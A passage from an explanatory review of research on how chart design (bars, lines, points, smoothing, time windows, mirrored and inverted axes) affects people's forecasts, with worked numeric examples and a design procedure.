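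Filled areas under lines may have a similar effect. Correll and Heer (2017), as described by Reimers and Harvey, asked people to fit a trend to 100 values drawn as points, as a line or as a line with a filled area below it. People placed the trend lower with the filled area than with the plain line. But in the two shading experiments, the fill had no overall effect on forecasts. This may be because people fitting a trend focus on the filled part of the chart, while forecasters work in the empty space to its right.

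### What a line suggests

Lines encourage readers to see continuous change even where it makes no sense. Zacks and Tversky (1999) showed people charts with only two values, such as the average heights of women and men. Some of those who saw a line said, in effect, that the more male someone is, the taller they are. People who saw bars were more likely to compare the two groups.

This helps explain the hurricane experiments, since a line between two years suggests that one leads to the other. It is also a reason to expect lines to help with real trends, where the values do belong to a continuous pattern.

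However, trends don't always look steeper as lines. Reimers and Harvey cite a 1984 study by Simcox, which asked people whether charts were sharply increasing. A line had to be steeper than a row of bars before people said it was. Bars therefore made growth look sharper in this study, although they led to lower forecasts of growth in another.

### Estimating averages from bars and lines

Readers who forecast a series without a trend need to estimate its average, so errors in reading averages could affect their forecasts. Xiong, Ceja and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments, with 12 students in each analysis, for *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs* (2019). The students saw a chart for half a second and then marked the average height on an empty frame. In the first experiment, they placed the average about 4.5 pixels too low for lines and 4.2 pixels too high for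 bars, on a frame 140 pixels tall. The errors were about as large when the lines and bars were flat, so they do not depend on the difficulty of averaging uneven data.

If errors like these carried over to forecasts, people would forecast higher from bars than from lines, but Reimers and Harvey found the opposite. The students also placed the average of hanging bars too high, which means they remembered those bars as too short. They remembered ordinary bars as too tall, so a general tendency to shorten bars cannot explain both errors.

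*Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, a 2021 study, contradicts Xiong and colleagues' result for ordinary bars. When people estimated the average of several bars, their answers shifted towards the inside of the bars, whether the bars pointed up or down. Adding confidence intervals or drawing a border did not reduce the bias. The conflict may come from the task, because Xiong and colleagues' students had to remember a chart they had seen only briefly. Tumen and Boduroglu let people look for up to seven seconds and found no significant difference in how accurately people estimated averages from bars, lines and points. They concluded that forecasts from bars were less accurate because of how people made them, not because of how people had summarised the past.

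Xiong and colleagues also found that when a chart showed two series and the students estimated the average of one, their answers moved towards the other by up to about 3 pixels, whether the other series was a line or a set of bars. A chart that shows sales below a target could therefore make the sales seem slightly higher than they were.

Lines can distort averages in another way when some parts of a series are more jagged than others. Suppose a line is flat at 40 for ten periods and then zigzags evenly around 100 for ten more. The average is 70. On the page, each flat piece is 0.5 cm long. Each zigzag piece covers the same width but also rises or falls by 1.2 cm, so its length is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 cm. Leaving out the jump between the two halves, there are 5 cm of line at 40 and 13 cm around 100. A reader who gave every centimetre of line equal weight would estimate the average as:

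(5 × 40 + 13 × 100) / 18 = 83

Moritz, Padilla and colleagues (2023), in *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability*, found that real readers make a much smaller error in this direction. They asked 420 people to drag a horizontal line to the average price of an invented share. When one part of the series was made more variable, people's estimates moved towards that part by 3% of the scale for lines and 0.69% for points. On an axis from 0 to 200, that is 6 units and 1.4 units.

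Moritz and colleagues explained this by saying that the longer, busier parts of a line attract more attention. To test the idea, they also drew points at equal distances along the line, which puts more points in the jagged parts. The shift with these points was 5%, which seemed to support their explanation.

Long (2026), in *Are Average Estimates in Line Graphs Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability?*, used the same data to challenge that conclusion. In the example above, points spaced evenly along the line would average about 83, so someone who answered 83 would have read the chart correctly. Moritz and colleagues would have counted this as an error, because they compared all answers with the average of the original series. When Long compared the answers with the average of the points on the chart, the error for the variable series fell to almost zero. The difference between lines and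 ordinary points remains, but the explanation based on attention now has much less support.

People also use different methods with different marks. About a quarter of those who saw ordinary points told Moritz and colleagues that they had tried to leave equal numbers of points above and below their line. This method finds the median, or middle value, instead of the average. The two are close in a symmetrical series, but a few extremely high values will make the median lower than the average. A designer who wants forecasts to start from the average should therefore draw and label it.

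### Which mark to use for which forecast

Points are the best choice for a series with no trend and little connection between neighbouring values, such as yearly counts of rare accidents. A designer can check for a connection by calculating the correlation between each value and the one before it. The hurricane experiments support using points for single forecasts, probabilities and ranges. The choice matters most when the latest value is unusual.

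Lines suit data in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated, such as a patient's temperature or the water level in a reservoir. This advice is an inference from how people misjudge such series, because the experiments did not compare bars, lines or points on strongly correlated data. Lines also help when a chart shows several series, because readers can follow each line, while points from different series would be hard to tell apart.

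If readers tend to forecast a steadily rising series too low, lines or points are better than bars. Reimers and Harvey found that points led to slightly higher forecasts than lines for rising sales, but not for falling ones, and Tumen and Boduroglu found no difference in accuracy between the two. The designer can therefore choose between lines and points on practical grounds. Points suit a noisy series because they show the scatter without emphasising each jump, while a line suits a series where the order of events matters.

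Bars, drawn on an axis that starts at zero, suit readers who need to compare amounts across periods or categories, but they are a poor default for forecasting. A report that needs bars for its totals can use a separate line or point chart of the same data for forecasting. Some charts instead combine bars with a smoothed line, which gives readers another shape to extend when they forecast.

A stepped line is an alternative when each value covers a whole period, such as a monthly total or an interest rate that stays fixed between meetings. It keeps the periods distinct without enclosing the space below them. It is safer to leave the area under the line empty, because a dark fill may make a line affect readers more like a bar does.

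## Choosing how much to smooth and how much of the past to show

Smoothing a chart's data replaces each value with an average of the values around it, which hides noise that readers might otherwise copy into their forecasts. It can also remove a pattern that has nothing to do with the quantity itself. Daily COVID-19 counts, for example, usually dipped on Sundays, when few cases were reported, and peaked on Mondays.

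Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023), in *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, observed that news outlets commonly dealt with this by drawing a backward moving average, which averages the current observation with the ones just before it. For seven days:

smoothed value = (today + yesterday + … + six days ago) / 7

A seven-day average removes the weekly reporting pattern because any seven consecutive days include one Sunday and one Monday. Suppose there are 100 cases every day, but 40 are reported on Sundays and 160 on Mondays. The seven-day average is always 100. A five-day average, which some outlets used, ranges from 88 to 112, depending on which of the two days it includes.

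### The lag

An average of the latest N values lags behind a steadily rising series by (N − 1)/2 observations, according to *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (2025), a paper about software for fusion research. A seven-day average of daily counts therefore lags by three days. If cases have risen by 10 a day to reach 100, the last seven counts run from 40 to 100, and their average is 70, which was the count three days ago. A reader who extends the average line at the correct slope will forecast 140 cases for a week from now, but there will be 170 if the rise continues at the same rate.

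When growth is exponential, the gap between the seven-day average and the latest count grows with the series. If cases double every three days, the last seven daily counts are 100%, 79%, 63%, 50%, 40%, 31% and 25% of today's, and their average is about 56%. The average also doubles every three days, so someone who extends its line perfectly will get the growth rate right but forecast 44% too few cases at every horizon.

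The lag also delays turning points. In the table, cases rise by 10 a day to a peak of 100 and then fall by 10 a day. The last column shows a centred average, which covers the current day and the three days on either side.

| Days after the peak | Cases | Backward average | Centred average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 83 |
| 3 | 70 | 83 | 70 |
| 6 | 40 | 70 | 40 |

Three days after the peak, cases have fallen by 30%, but the backward average has only just stopped rising. Both averages lower the peak from 100 to 83.

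Each day, the backward average changes by a seventh of the difference between today's count and the count seven days ago. It therefore keeps rising as long as each day's count is higher than the count a week earlier. A single odd day also produces two false steps in the line. If a health authority adds a backlog of 700 old cases to one day's figure, the line jumps by 100, stays high for a week and then drops by 100.

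Errors at the end of a line matter more than errors elsewhere because readers of line charts place their forecasts especially close to the last value, as in the hurricane experiments.

### Other ways to smooth

A centred seven-day average has the same values as a backward one, plotted three days earlier. It puts a symmetrical peak on the correct day, but it has no values for the last three days, where a forecaster wants to start.

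Statistics Canada's *Trend-cycle estimation* (2026) describes a compromise for smoothing monthly economic data. The agency uses a weighted average of up to 13 months, centred on the month being estimated, with most of the weight on the nearest months. For the latest month it has only that month and the six before it, so it scales up those seven weights so they total 1. In a steadily rising series, the latest point lags by about one month and the point before it by half a month, while earlier points hardly lag. Statistics Canada draws the latest four months as a dotted line because new data will change them and may move a turning point. It also warns that the line is not a forecast.

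An exponentially weighted average gives the latest value the most weight and older values less and less. It reacts faster to a sudden jump than a simple average does. But with the usual setting for a seven-day span, it lags a steady rise by three days, just as the simple average does, and it doesn't fully remove a weekly pattern. A backward median, the middle value of the last seven, also lags a steady rise by three days, but a single backlog day doesn't distort it.

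Proma and Rosen (2026), in *How to Simplify a Line Chart*, compared 19 methods on 80 real series, including share prices, temperatures and unemployment figures. They calculated how well each method kept features such as the trend, slope and peaks, relative to how simple it made the line. Sliding averages, sliding medians and Gaussian filters, which give nearby values the most weight, earned top grades on nearly every measure. Most methods that keep a few of the original points and join them did much worse. How well a method kept the peaks depended heavily on the data.

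Proma and Rosen did not test their measures on readers, and they graded the whole line, while forecasters rely mostly on its end. Still, their results suggest that a plain average is good enough for most charts. Its length and how it handles the last few values probably matter more than using a more complex formula.

A seven-day average looks very smooth on a chart covering 30 days and jagged on one covering 360. On a plot 16 cm wide, seven days take up 3.7 cm of the first chart and 0.3 cm of the second. Stein and colleagues note that share-price charts commonly smooth more when they cover a longer period, while pandemic charts used a seven-day average whatever period they covered. They suggest scaling the averaging window to the period shown, but did not test this. A 28-day average smooths a 360-day chart about as much as a seven-day average smooths a 90-day one. It still removes the weekly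 pattern, because 28 is a multiple of seven, but it lags by 13.5 days if each point averages only the most recent 28 days.

### An experiment with COVID-19 charts

In November 2022, Stein and colleagues recruited 999 people from six English-speaking countries to look at 10 charts each of real COVID-19 case counts. Each chart covered 30, 90, 180 or 360 days and showed daily counts as bars, the seven-day backward average as a line, or both. For each length, the researchers picked three series from different countries, one rising at the end, one falling and one flat. They also used mirrored copies, which gave inconclusive results.

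Participants used a mouse to draw how they thought the data would continue. Those who saw only bars also drew a smooth trend line over the past data. Everyone then said whether they saw a repeating pattern, and whether cases were mainly rising, falling or neither over the whole period.

Stein and colleagues excluded failed attention checks, the fastest and slowest answers, and drawings that people weren't confident about. This left 5,849 trials for the questions and 2,714 for the drawings. The table shows the hypotheses they registered in advance.

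| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People see repeating patterns more often when bars are present | Supported: 23 percentage points more trials (95% interval 21 to 26) |
| People see an upward or downward trend more often when the line is present | Supported: 9 percentage points more trials (7 to 12) |
| The line makes people's continuations less steep | Inconclusive: difference in slope of 0.01 (0.00 to 0.03) |
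| The line makes people's continuations more alike | Weak support: less spread overall, but no significant difference for most series |
| People see fewer trends in longer time windows | Some support: correlation of −0.39 |
| This happens mainly when the line is present | Some support: correlation of −0.59 with the line and 0 without it |
| People smooth less than the seven-day average in short windows and more in long ones | Inconclusive |

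The repeating pattern was probably the weekly reporting cycle, although Stein and colleagues didn't ask people which pattern they saw. Smoothing hides this cycle, which helps readers judge where the epidemic is going. But someone predicting next Sunday's reported count needs to know that Sunday counts are low, so smoothing would make that forecast worse.

The second result also does not mean that the line helped people see trends correctly. Stein and colleagues deliberately did not decide which series had a real trend, so some of the extra trends people saw may have been spurious.

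The results on time windows are harder to interpret, because the 30-day and 360-day charts showed different series. A year of COVID-19 data often contains several waves and no overall direction, which could explain why people saw fewer trends in it. But people who saw the same series as bars only did not see fewer trends in the longer charts. The line therefore seems to matter, perhaps because a seven-day average makes 30 days of data look like one smooth movement.

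The line seems to bring readers' predictions closer together, but people who saw only bars had to judge where the trend stood on the last day as well as where it would go next. Some of the disagreement in their predictions may have come from that first judgment.

### What the drawings looked like

Stein and colleagues also described individual charts. These observations are useful for generating explanations, but the researchers chose the charts by eye and did not test the differences statistically.

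On one chart, cases rose throughout the period. People who saw only bars agreed that the rise would continue, but people who also saw the average line were split. That line had a sharp kink at its right-hand end, and many people seem to have mistaken the kink for the top of a peak, so they drew a fall.

A single day can cause such a kink. Suppose cases have been rising by 10 a day and reached 300 yesterday. If a laboratory reports late and today's count is 170 instead of 310, the seven-day average falls by 10, because the count a week ago was 240 and (170 − 240)/7 = −10. The late report looks like a turning point on the line, but appears as just one short bar among the daily counts.

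On a 360-day chart that ended with a rise, people in both groups expected cases to fall again soon. Those who saw the average then drew another peak, repeating the earlier waves, although the chart didn't show when the next wave would come.

Stein and colleagues also thought that people adjusted their smoothing to the number of days a chart showed. On a 30-day chart, people's trend lines followed the bars more closely than the seven-day average did, and on a 360-day chart their lines were smoother than that average. The registered test did not confirm this. The drawing tool may be part of the reason, because it turned backward mouse movements into sudden vertical jumps.

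### Why bars led to higher forecasts

Stein and colleagues compared two charts and found that people who saw only bars drew higher forecasts than people who saw bars and the average. The difference was slight on a 30-day chart and large on a 360-day one. This seems to contradict Reimers and Harvey, who found that people made lower forecasts from bars than from lines or points.

However, Reimers and Harvey plotted the same values with each type of mark, while Stein and colleagues' line showed an average of the past week. When cases are rising, that average lies below the latest bars, so people who extend the line start from a lower level. This fits the small difference on the 30-day chart, where the data ended with only a gentle slope.

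The tasks also differed. Reimers and Harvey's participants added new bars to the chart and apparently made them too short. Stein and colleagues' participants drew a line across existing bars and tended to keep it above the tops, as if they disliked drawing through the bars. In the example with 40 cases on Sundays and 160 on Mondays, a line that clears every bar has to reach 160, although the average is 100.

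Data from periods when cases are falling could separate these two explanations. The average then lies above the latest bars, so the lag should lead people who see only bars to draw lower predictions. Reluctance to draw through bars should lead them to draw higher predictions whether cases are rising or falling. The registered analysis cannot distinguish the two explanations because it compared the slopes of people's lines, not their heights.

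The observation that readers predict higher values from bars is not yet a reason to use bars to raise forecasts. It comes from a few charts, and both explanations for it depend on details that many charts don't share.

### Trends and peaks in noisy lines

People can often see a trend without any smoothing. In *Visual Stenography*, Proma, Correll and colleagues (2025) asked 20 engineering students to redraw nine line charts on a tablet and emphasise what they thought was important. The charts showed real series with up to five levels of added noise, from none to a great deal.

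Of the 180 sketches, 64% kept all the main features, including the noise. Another 16% left out only the noise, and 18% kept the trend but dropped any repeating patterns, peaks and valleys. The noisier the chart, the more often students kept only the trend.

For most series, the students drew the trend about as accurately with the most noise as with none. Noise reduced their accuracy more on peaks and valleys. Among the seven series where these were prominent, the error grew by 44% to 85% in four and shrank in three. Students usually showed that a pattern repeated, but often got the number or height of the cycles wrong. A forecaster who misremembers a seasonal pattern this way could predict the next peak for the wrong month.

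Proma and colleagues conclude that smoothing may be unnecessary for showing a trend if the noise is moderate. This is compatible with Stein and colleagues' finding that a line makes people report more trends. The students in Proma and colleagues' study all had experience of visualisation research, could look at the chart while they copied it, and didn't have to decide whether the series had a trend.

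Peaks are a better reason to change the chart, but a moving average is a poor choice because it flattens them. Labeling the important peaks is safer, and Proma and colleagues also recommend it. When 12 of the students later ranked features by importance, most put the trend first and noise last. One student pointed out that extreme values matter a great deal on a chart of a patient's heart rate.

### Monthly averages, split panels and spirals

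Aggregating the data also simplifies a dense chart, for example by plotting monthly averages instead of daily values. *Evaluating Line Chart Strategies for Mitigating Density of Temporal Data* compared aggregation with a trellis of yearly panels and a spiral with one turn per year, both of which keep every daily value.

The 72 participants saw three years of data on subjects such as share prices, crime and humidity. They predicted whether a series would be higher, lower or the same a month later, once with each layout and once with a standard daily line chart. Only the predictions from panels (p = 0.003) and spirals (p < 0.001) differed significantly from those made with the daily chart. The study didn't compare the predictions with what happened next, so its results don't show which layout gave the best forecasts.

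Panels and spirals made people worse at identifying the type of trend. With panels, readers have to mentally connect the end of one year to the start of the next, and spirals are unfamiliar. Yet people were about equally confident in their predictions from all four charts, so readers may not notice when they are having trouble with a layout.

In a separate task, participants divided an imaginary $100 between two companies, one shown in a standard chart and the other in one of the alternatives. When both charts showed the same rise, participants split the money about equally if the alternative used monthly averages, but gave more to the company in the standard chart if the alternative used panels. With spirals, the average split was close to equal, but individual choices varied widely.

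Monthly averages are therefore the safest of these alternatives for a forecast. They still lag, because January's average describes the middle of the month and is about two weeks old when the month ends. If the latest month is incomplete, its average may also cover an unusual mix of days, so the designer should label it as provisional or leave it out.

### How much of the past to show

Changing a chart's time window, the length of past data it shows, can reverse the apparent trend. If monthly orders were 80, 70, 60, 50, 55 and 60, a chart of all six months shows a fall of 20, and a chart of the last three shows a rise of 10. Both charts are accurate, but neither is enough to predict which movement will continue.

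The window also affects the vertical axis. Suppose cases rose from 100 to 150 in the past month, after a peak of 2,000 last winter. On a chart of just that month, with an axis from 0 to 150, the rise fills a third of the height. If the window includes the winter, the axis has to reach 2,000, and the same rise fills only 2.5% of the height.

More data can make forecasts better or worse. *When does more mean worse?* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2019) reports two experiments in which people's errors shrank as the series grew from five values to 20 and then to 40, but also when it was cut from five values to two or one. Theocharis and Harvey think people with very little data use a simple rule, such as repeating the last value, and people with a lot of data look for a pattern to continue. With about five values, neither method works well.

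A forecast chart should therefore show at least 20 values if they are available, and 40 is better. Aggregating the data can leave too few, since a year of daily counts becomes only 12 monthly averages. The advice assumes the old data are still relevant. Sales from before a company doubled its prices may do little to help readers predict next year's sales.

A short window can also affect how people trade. In *History Matters* (2022), 1,041 retail investors traded using price charts that covered shorter or longer periods. Past prices in the experiment did not help predict future ones, and the investors knew the range of possible returns and how likely each was. Those with shorter charts still traded more and lost more money to fees, but took no more or less risk on average. Investors who saw only the latest price change paid about 50% more in fees than those who saw the last 25.

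### When agreement is misleading

Stein and colleagues suggest that a smoothed line makes it easier to communicate where a series is heading, because readers agree more about the direction. They also warn about pigeonholing readers. The agreement is useful only if it is right, and they did not compare people's drawings with later case counts.

Forecasts can agree closely and still be less accurate, as the series that rises by 10 a day shows. Today's count is 100, the seven-day average is 70 and next week's count will be 170. Suppose three readers continue the average and forecast 136, 140 and 144. Three others see only bars and forecast 140, 170 and 200. The first group's forecasts are much closer together, but their average is 30 too low. The second group's average is exactly right. The average individual error is also larger in the first group, at 30 compared with 20.

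Smoothing helps if readers disagree because each focuses on a different random fluctuation. It does harm if the smoothed line's lag, or a kink in it, misleads them all in the same way. In either case, agreement about the recent level of a series is useful as long as the line shows that level correctly, but agreement about its future is worth little until someone has compared the forecasts with real outcomes.

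### A procedure for smoothing and choosing the window

The steps below use the example of a hospital that wants staff to forecast emergency visits two weeks ahead. Visits follow a weekly pattern.

1. Decide whether readers will forecast single days or an average. If the hospital needs to plan next Saturday's shifts, staff have to see the weekly pattern, so the chart should show daily values. If it needs the average number of visits per day, a smoothed line is suitable.

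2. Choose a window with at least 20 to 40 values and at least two full cycles of any pattern that readers should continue. Ninety days is enough for a weekly pattern. A winter peak needs two years or more, which can go in a second chart of weekly averages.

3. Try half the window and twice the window. If the trend changes direction, show the longer period and mark where the recent movement began.

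4. Match the average to the pattern that it should remove, which means seven days for a weekly pattern and 12 months for a yearly one. On a much longer chart, use a multiple of that length, such as 28 days. If there is no known pattern and the trend is already clear, leave the data unsmoothed.

5. Centre the average so that turning points appear on the right dates. End the line where the complete averages end, or continue it as a dotted line labelled "provisional". If the chart has to use a backward average, label it "average of the past 7 days" and print the latest daily count beside it.

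6. Check the end of the line. Recalculate the average without the latest day, and if a bend disappears, look for a late report or a backlog before publishing. If the bend stays on the chart, explain it in a note.

7. Decide whether to keep the raw data. Faint points behind the line let readers see the noise, the peaks and any gap between the average and the latest values, and they avoid the problem of drawing through bars. Leave the raw data out only if their pattern is purely a reporting artefact, and tell readers where to find them.

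## Choosing which direction is up

A chart of a weakening labour market can show unemployment rising or employment falling. Designers and researchers can turn a line upside down in three ways. The results can look alike, but each method treats the numbers differently.

- **Mirrored data** are a series flipped top to bottom, so that every rise becomes an equal fall. The formula is new value = minimum + maximum − old value. The new numbers are invented, so mirrored data belong in experiments.
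- **An inverted axis** has values that increase downwards. The data stay the same.
- **A complementary quantity** is the rest of the same total, such as employed instead of unemployed people. The formula is new value = total − old value, and both versions are true.

Suppose a factory tests 1,000 items a month and finds 70, 76, 82, 88, 94 and then 100 faulty ones. The mirrored series runs from 100 down to 70. The line falls in the same way on an inverted axis, but its last point still represents 100 faulty items. The complement, the number of sound items, falls from 930 to 900.

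The complement changes by the same number of units as the original but by a very different percentage. When the number of faulty items rose by 43%, the number of sound items fell by 3%. On axes that start at zero, the rise covers 30% of the height of a plot that ends at 100, and the fall covers 3% of the height of a plot that ends at 1,000.

### A test with mirrored data

If a reader responds only to the shape of a line and ignores what it stands for, their forecast from mirrored data should equal their forecast from the original once it is flipped back with the formula that mirrored the data.

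In the factory example, the minimum and maximum add up to 170. If the trends continue for three more months, the original series reaches 118 and the mirrored one reaches 52. The table shows two readers who damp trends.

| Reader | Forecast from original | Forecast from mirrored data | Flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 112 | 58 | 170 − 58 = 112 |
| Fails | 112 | 64 | 170 − 64 = 106 |

The reader who passes is not accurate, because both forecasts are 6 units too flat. The reader who fails is 6 units too flat on the rising series and 12 on the falling one. That is the same as damping both series by 9 units and then moving both forecasts up by 3. In general:

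upward shift = (forecast from original + forecast from mirrored data − minimum − maximum) / 2

For the reader who fails, this gives (112 + 64 − 170) / 2 = 3. Stronger damping of falling series therefore combines ordinary damping with a tendency to forecast high, and the two may have different causes.

### Mirrored COVID-19 charts

In their experiment on smoothing, Stein and colleagues paired each of 12 series of case counts with a mirrored copy to see whether people would give opposite answers about opposite trends, and whether knowledge of the pandemic was influencing the results. They found the mirrored results hard to interpret and drew no firm statistical conclusion from them.

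The two versions did differ in one result, the inconclusive test of whether people smooth more heavily on charts of longer periods. The correlation was 0.26 for mirrored charts and −0.03 for the originals. Stein and colleagues' measure of smoothness depends on the squares of a line's slopes, which stay the same when the line is flipped, so readers who saw only shapes should have produced similar correlations. The researchers could not explain the difference and suspected that some other effect was responsible.

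They also compared the forecasts people drew on one pair of charts, an original that ended with a high case count and a mirrored copy that ended with a low one. On both charts, the typical reader's drawing repeated a pattern from earlier in the series. But three-quarters of the people who saw the original drew an immediate fall, while a smaller share of those who saw the copy drew an immediate rise, so the copy's forecasts did not match the original's when flipped back.

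Stein and colleagues offer several explanations. Mirrored case counts often look artificial, so people may not have treated them as real data. People may also pay special attention to bad news and fear a rise, or remember past waves so vividly that they expect another. They also know some things about epidemics, for example that new cases can't increase forever.

For this pair of charts, knowledge of epidemics seems to explain the drawings better than fear does. Readers were slow to draw a rise from a low count and quick to draw a fall from a high one, the opposite of what we would expect from fearful readers. Someone who knows that waves pass, and that case counts can stay low for months, would draw roughly what these readers drew. But this is only one pair, and the researchers picked it by eye.

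The design can't separate these explanations, because all the participants knew that the charts showed COVID-19 cases and because mirroring changes many things at once. Mirroring reverses the trend at the end of the series and moves the last value closer to zero or further from it. Sunday's dips become spikes, and a sharp peak between two quiet periods becomes a sharp valley between two plateaus. Showing the same pairs of charts under a neutral label would show how much the predictions depend on the subject.

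### Why falling trends look temporary

Many forecasting experiments have found that people damp falling trends more than rising ones. *Going up – going down* (1997), by O'Connor, Remus and Griggs, is one of the studies usually cited for this. Tumen and Boduroglu report that people's forecasts also vary more for falling series, and that people give wider prediction intervals for them.

Harvey and Reimers discuss three explanations. People may have seen more rising series than falling ones, so a fall looks less likely to last. They may be optimistic, and most experiments used quantities such as sales and profits, for which higher is better. Or, as O'Connor and his colleagues suggested, they may expect managers to try to stop a fall but leave a rise alone.

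These explanations imply different forecasts for a company's losses. If people simply expect series to rise, it shouldn't matter whether a chart shows profits or losses. If they are optimistic or expect managers to act, they should damp the trend more when losses are rising than when they are falling.

Harvey and Reimers tested this in the experiment where each person saw only one series. They made the falling series by reflecting the rising ones, and told some people that the chart showed profits and others that it showed losses. Averaging over rising and falling series cancelled out the damping. On that average, forecasts of profits were 0.4 pixels above the trend and forecasts of losses were 2.1 pixels below it. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.003) and was larger for more distant periods.

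The subject of the chart therefore matters, but its effect in this experiment was small. The gap of 2.5 pixels is less than half the straight-line series' rise in one period. The gap also cannot explain why people in the same experiment damped rising lines more than falling ones, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

The result doesn't show whether people were optimistic or expected managers to act. Harvey and Reimers slightly favour optimism because they had found a similar gap between profits and losses in series with no trend. They suggest repeating the experiment with something nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. If people still forecast fewer eruptions than the trend implies, optimism would be the more likely cause.

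Readers' expertise may also affect their predictions. Tumen and Boduroglu cite a 1993 study by De Bondt in which financial experts tended to predict that trends in share prices would reverse, while non-experts tended to predict that they would continue.

### Removing the subject

Tumen and Boduroglu's charts did not show what the numbers measured, yet readers' forecasts stayed closer to the past average for falling series than for rising ones. The table splits readers' average forecasts for three periods ahead into an upward shift and damping, on the scale from 0 to 12. The split is approximate because Tumen and Boduroglu reported how far forecasts were from the average, but not whether they were above or below it.

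| Mark | Upward shift | Damping |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Points | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bars | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The upward shift was about the same for bars, lines and points, but only bars produced clear damping. With lines and points, the tendency to forecast high accounts for nearly all of the apparent damping of falling series and steepening of rising ones.

The fact that most quantities can't be negative is unlikely to explain why people stopped short of zero here. The trend's next value was the same for the rising, falling and flat series, and it had to be about 4.8 or more for the rising series to fit above zero. Three periods ahead, the falling trend would still have been at about 4.

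Ciccione and Dehaene used scatterplots with no stated subject and found that people forecast too high for rising trends and too low for falling ones. The lack of a general upward shift is evidence against the explanation that people like to place marks high on a chart. Tumen and Boduroglu tried to remove readers' expectations, but they point out that the label "Period" on their horizontal axis may have led some readers to imagine a quantity such as sales, which would have brought those expectations back.

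The floor at zero probably matters more in real data. A count of 70 that falls by 6 a month would be negative after 12 months, so the fall has to slow at some point. Many quantities also change by percentages. In the factory example, the last rise was from 94 to 100, or 6.4%, and the last fall in the mirrored series was from 76 to 70, or 7.9%. A reader who continues these percentages for three months will forecast 120.4 and 54.7. Those forecasts fail the mirror test with an upward shift of 2.5, even though the reader has no preference for high numbers. Failing the test can therefore be sensible when a quantity can't fall below zero.

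An inverted axis would help to separate the picture from the subject, because it reverses the line without changing the quantity.

| Chart | Line on the page | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary axis | rises | rises |
| Mirrored data, ordinary axis | falls | falls |
| Original data, inverted axis | falls | rises |
| Mirrored data, inverted axis | rises | falls |

If people damp a trend more whenever the line falls, the picture is the cause. If they damp it more whenever the quantity falls, the cause is the subject or the floor at zero, and repeating the same four charts with values far from zero would show which. None of the experiments above used this design. The evidence so far weakly favours readers' ideas about the quantity over the picture as the cause.

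### What an inverted axis does to readers

People in nearly all cultures and languages associate "more" with "up", according to *On the role of metaphor in information visualization* (2008). English speakers say that the crime rate is going up and ask someone to turn the heat down. The same article notes that bars pointing downwards almost always show a decrease, such as a fall in a share price. Someone who sees a falling line will therefore assume that a quantity is decreasing, unless they check the axis.

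A well-known chart of gun deaths in Florida has an inverted vertical axis, so readers can get the impression that gun murders fell after the state's 2005 "Stand Your Ground" law, when they rose.

O'Brien (2017), in *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, classes the inverted axis as message reversal and the truncated axis as message exaggeration. A reversal can lead readers to forecast a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a chart shows the faulty items on an inverted axis, with the last value, 100, printed beside the line. The number is rising by 6 a month, so the trend leads to 118 in three months. A reader who misses the inversion may think the number is falling by 6 a month and forecast 82, an error of 36, which is twice the expected change. The same reader would still mark the position for 118 if they extended the line with a ruler, so misreading the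 direction does most harm when readers answer in words or type a number.

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) tested common distortions like these and found that people were more likely to misinterpret the deceptive charts. O'Brien then tested whether accurate text would protect readers by giving 256 people a bar chart, a line chart and a bubble chart, each with a correct paragraph beside it. Those who saw deceptive versions still misinterpreted the data.

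Some designers invert an axis with good intentions. People associate "up" with good things as well as with large numbers. The blog post *“Semantic Clashes” in Data Visualization* observes that a rising measure looks like an improvement and a falling one like a decline. In a chart of murders, the two associations conflict because the line rises when things get worse. Inverting the axis would make the line fall as murders increase.

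In *Conceptual Metaphor and Graphical Convention Influence the Interpretation of Line Graphs* (2021), Woodin, Winter and Padilla tested whether this helps. In two experiments with 300 people each, participants answered questions about line charts of good quantities, such as vacation days, and bad ones, such as murders. Woodin's *dataviz*, a collection of the study's materials, lists six arrangements of the axes. Quantity was on either the vertical or the horizontal axis, and the vertical axis, the horizontal axis or neither was inverted. Each arrangement had four charts, showing a rising and a falling trend for both a good and a bad quantity.

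People found charts easier to interpret when "up" meant "good". But inverting the numbers on the axis made charts harder to interpret, and this effect outweighed the benefit. Woodin and colleagues therefore warn designers against inverting an axis to make "up" mean "good". Charts of good quantities were also easier to interpret than charts of bad ones, which is a modest argument for showing a complement, such as survivors instead of deaths. The experiments tested how well people understood the charts and did not test forecasts made from them.

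### When to turn a chart upside down

An inverted axis is defensible when readers already expect it. League tables put first place at the top, and charts of ocean depth put the surface there. A forecast of a team's rank or of the depth to water in a well can do the same.

An inverted axis can also work when the downward direction carries a meaning that readers will notice. PolicyViz's *the inverted vertical axes* (2020) defends a chart of war deaths whose red bars hang from zero at the top like dripping blood. Readers can still see that deaths declined from late 2007 because the bars get shorter. A line lacks this clue because it looks the same on an inverted axis as on an ordinary one. PolicyViz also describes how turning the chart the right way up, with a new colour and title, gives a more hopeful impression of the falling deaths. Choosing a direction therefore also means choosing an emphasis,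 which may not suit a chart meant for neutral forecasting.

When a designer wants good news to go up, plotting the complementary quantity on an ordinary axis, such as attendance instead of absence, is safer than inverting the axis. This works well if readers will act on the complement, as when a school needs to know how many pupils will attend, but it is a poor choice if it hides an important change. If the labour force stays the same size, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% means a fifth more people are unemployed, but a chart of employment shows it as a drop from 95% to 94%. Printing both the employment and unemployment rates at the end of the line prevents readers from overlooking the increase.

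The two versions also make it possible to check readers' forecasts against each other. If one group forecasts 7% unemployment and another 94% employment, the forecasts add up to 101%, so at least one is wrong. Both charts show real data, unlike a mirrored chart, so neither should look artificial.

Readers need help with an unusual direction before they start to interpret the line. Xu and Padilla (2025), in *Shifting Expectations for Encoding Rules Mitigates Misinterpretation of Connected Scatterplots*, studied charts in which time runs along a winding line, and whose direction people often misread. Changing what people expected of the chart reduced the mistakes. This suggests some ways to mark an inverted axis, although the study did not test them:

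- State the change in the title, for example "Faulty items rose from 70 to 100 a month".
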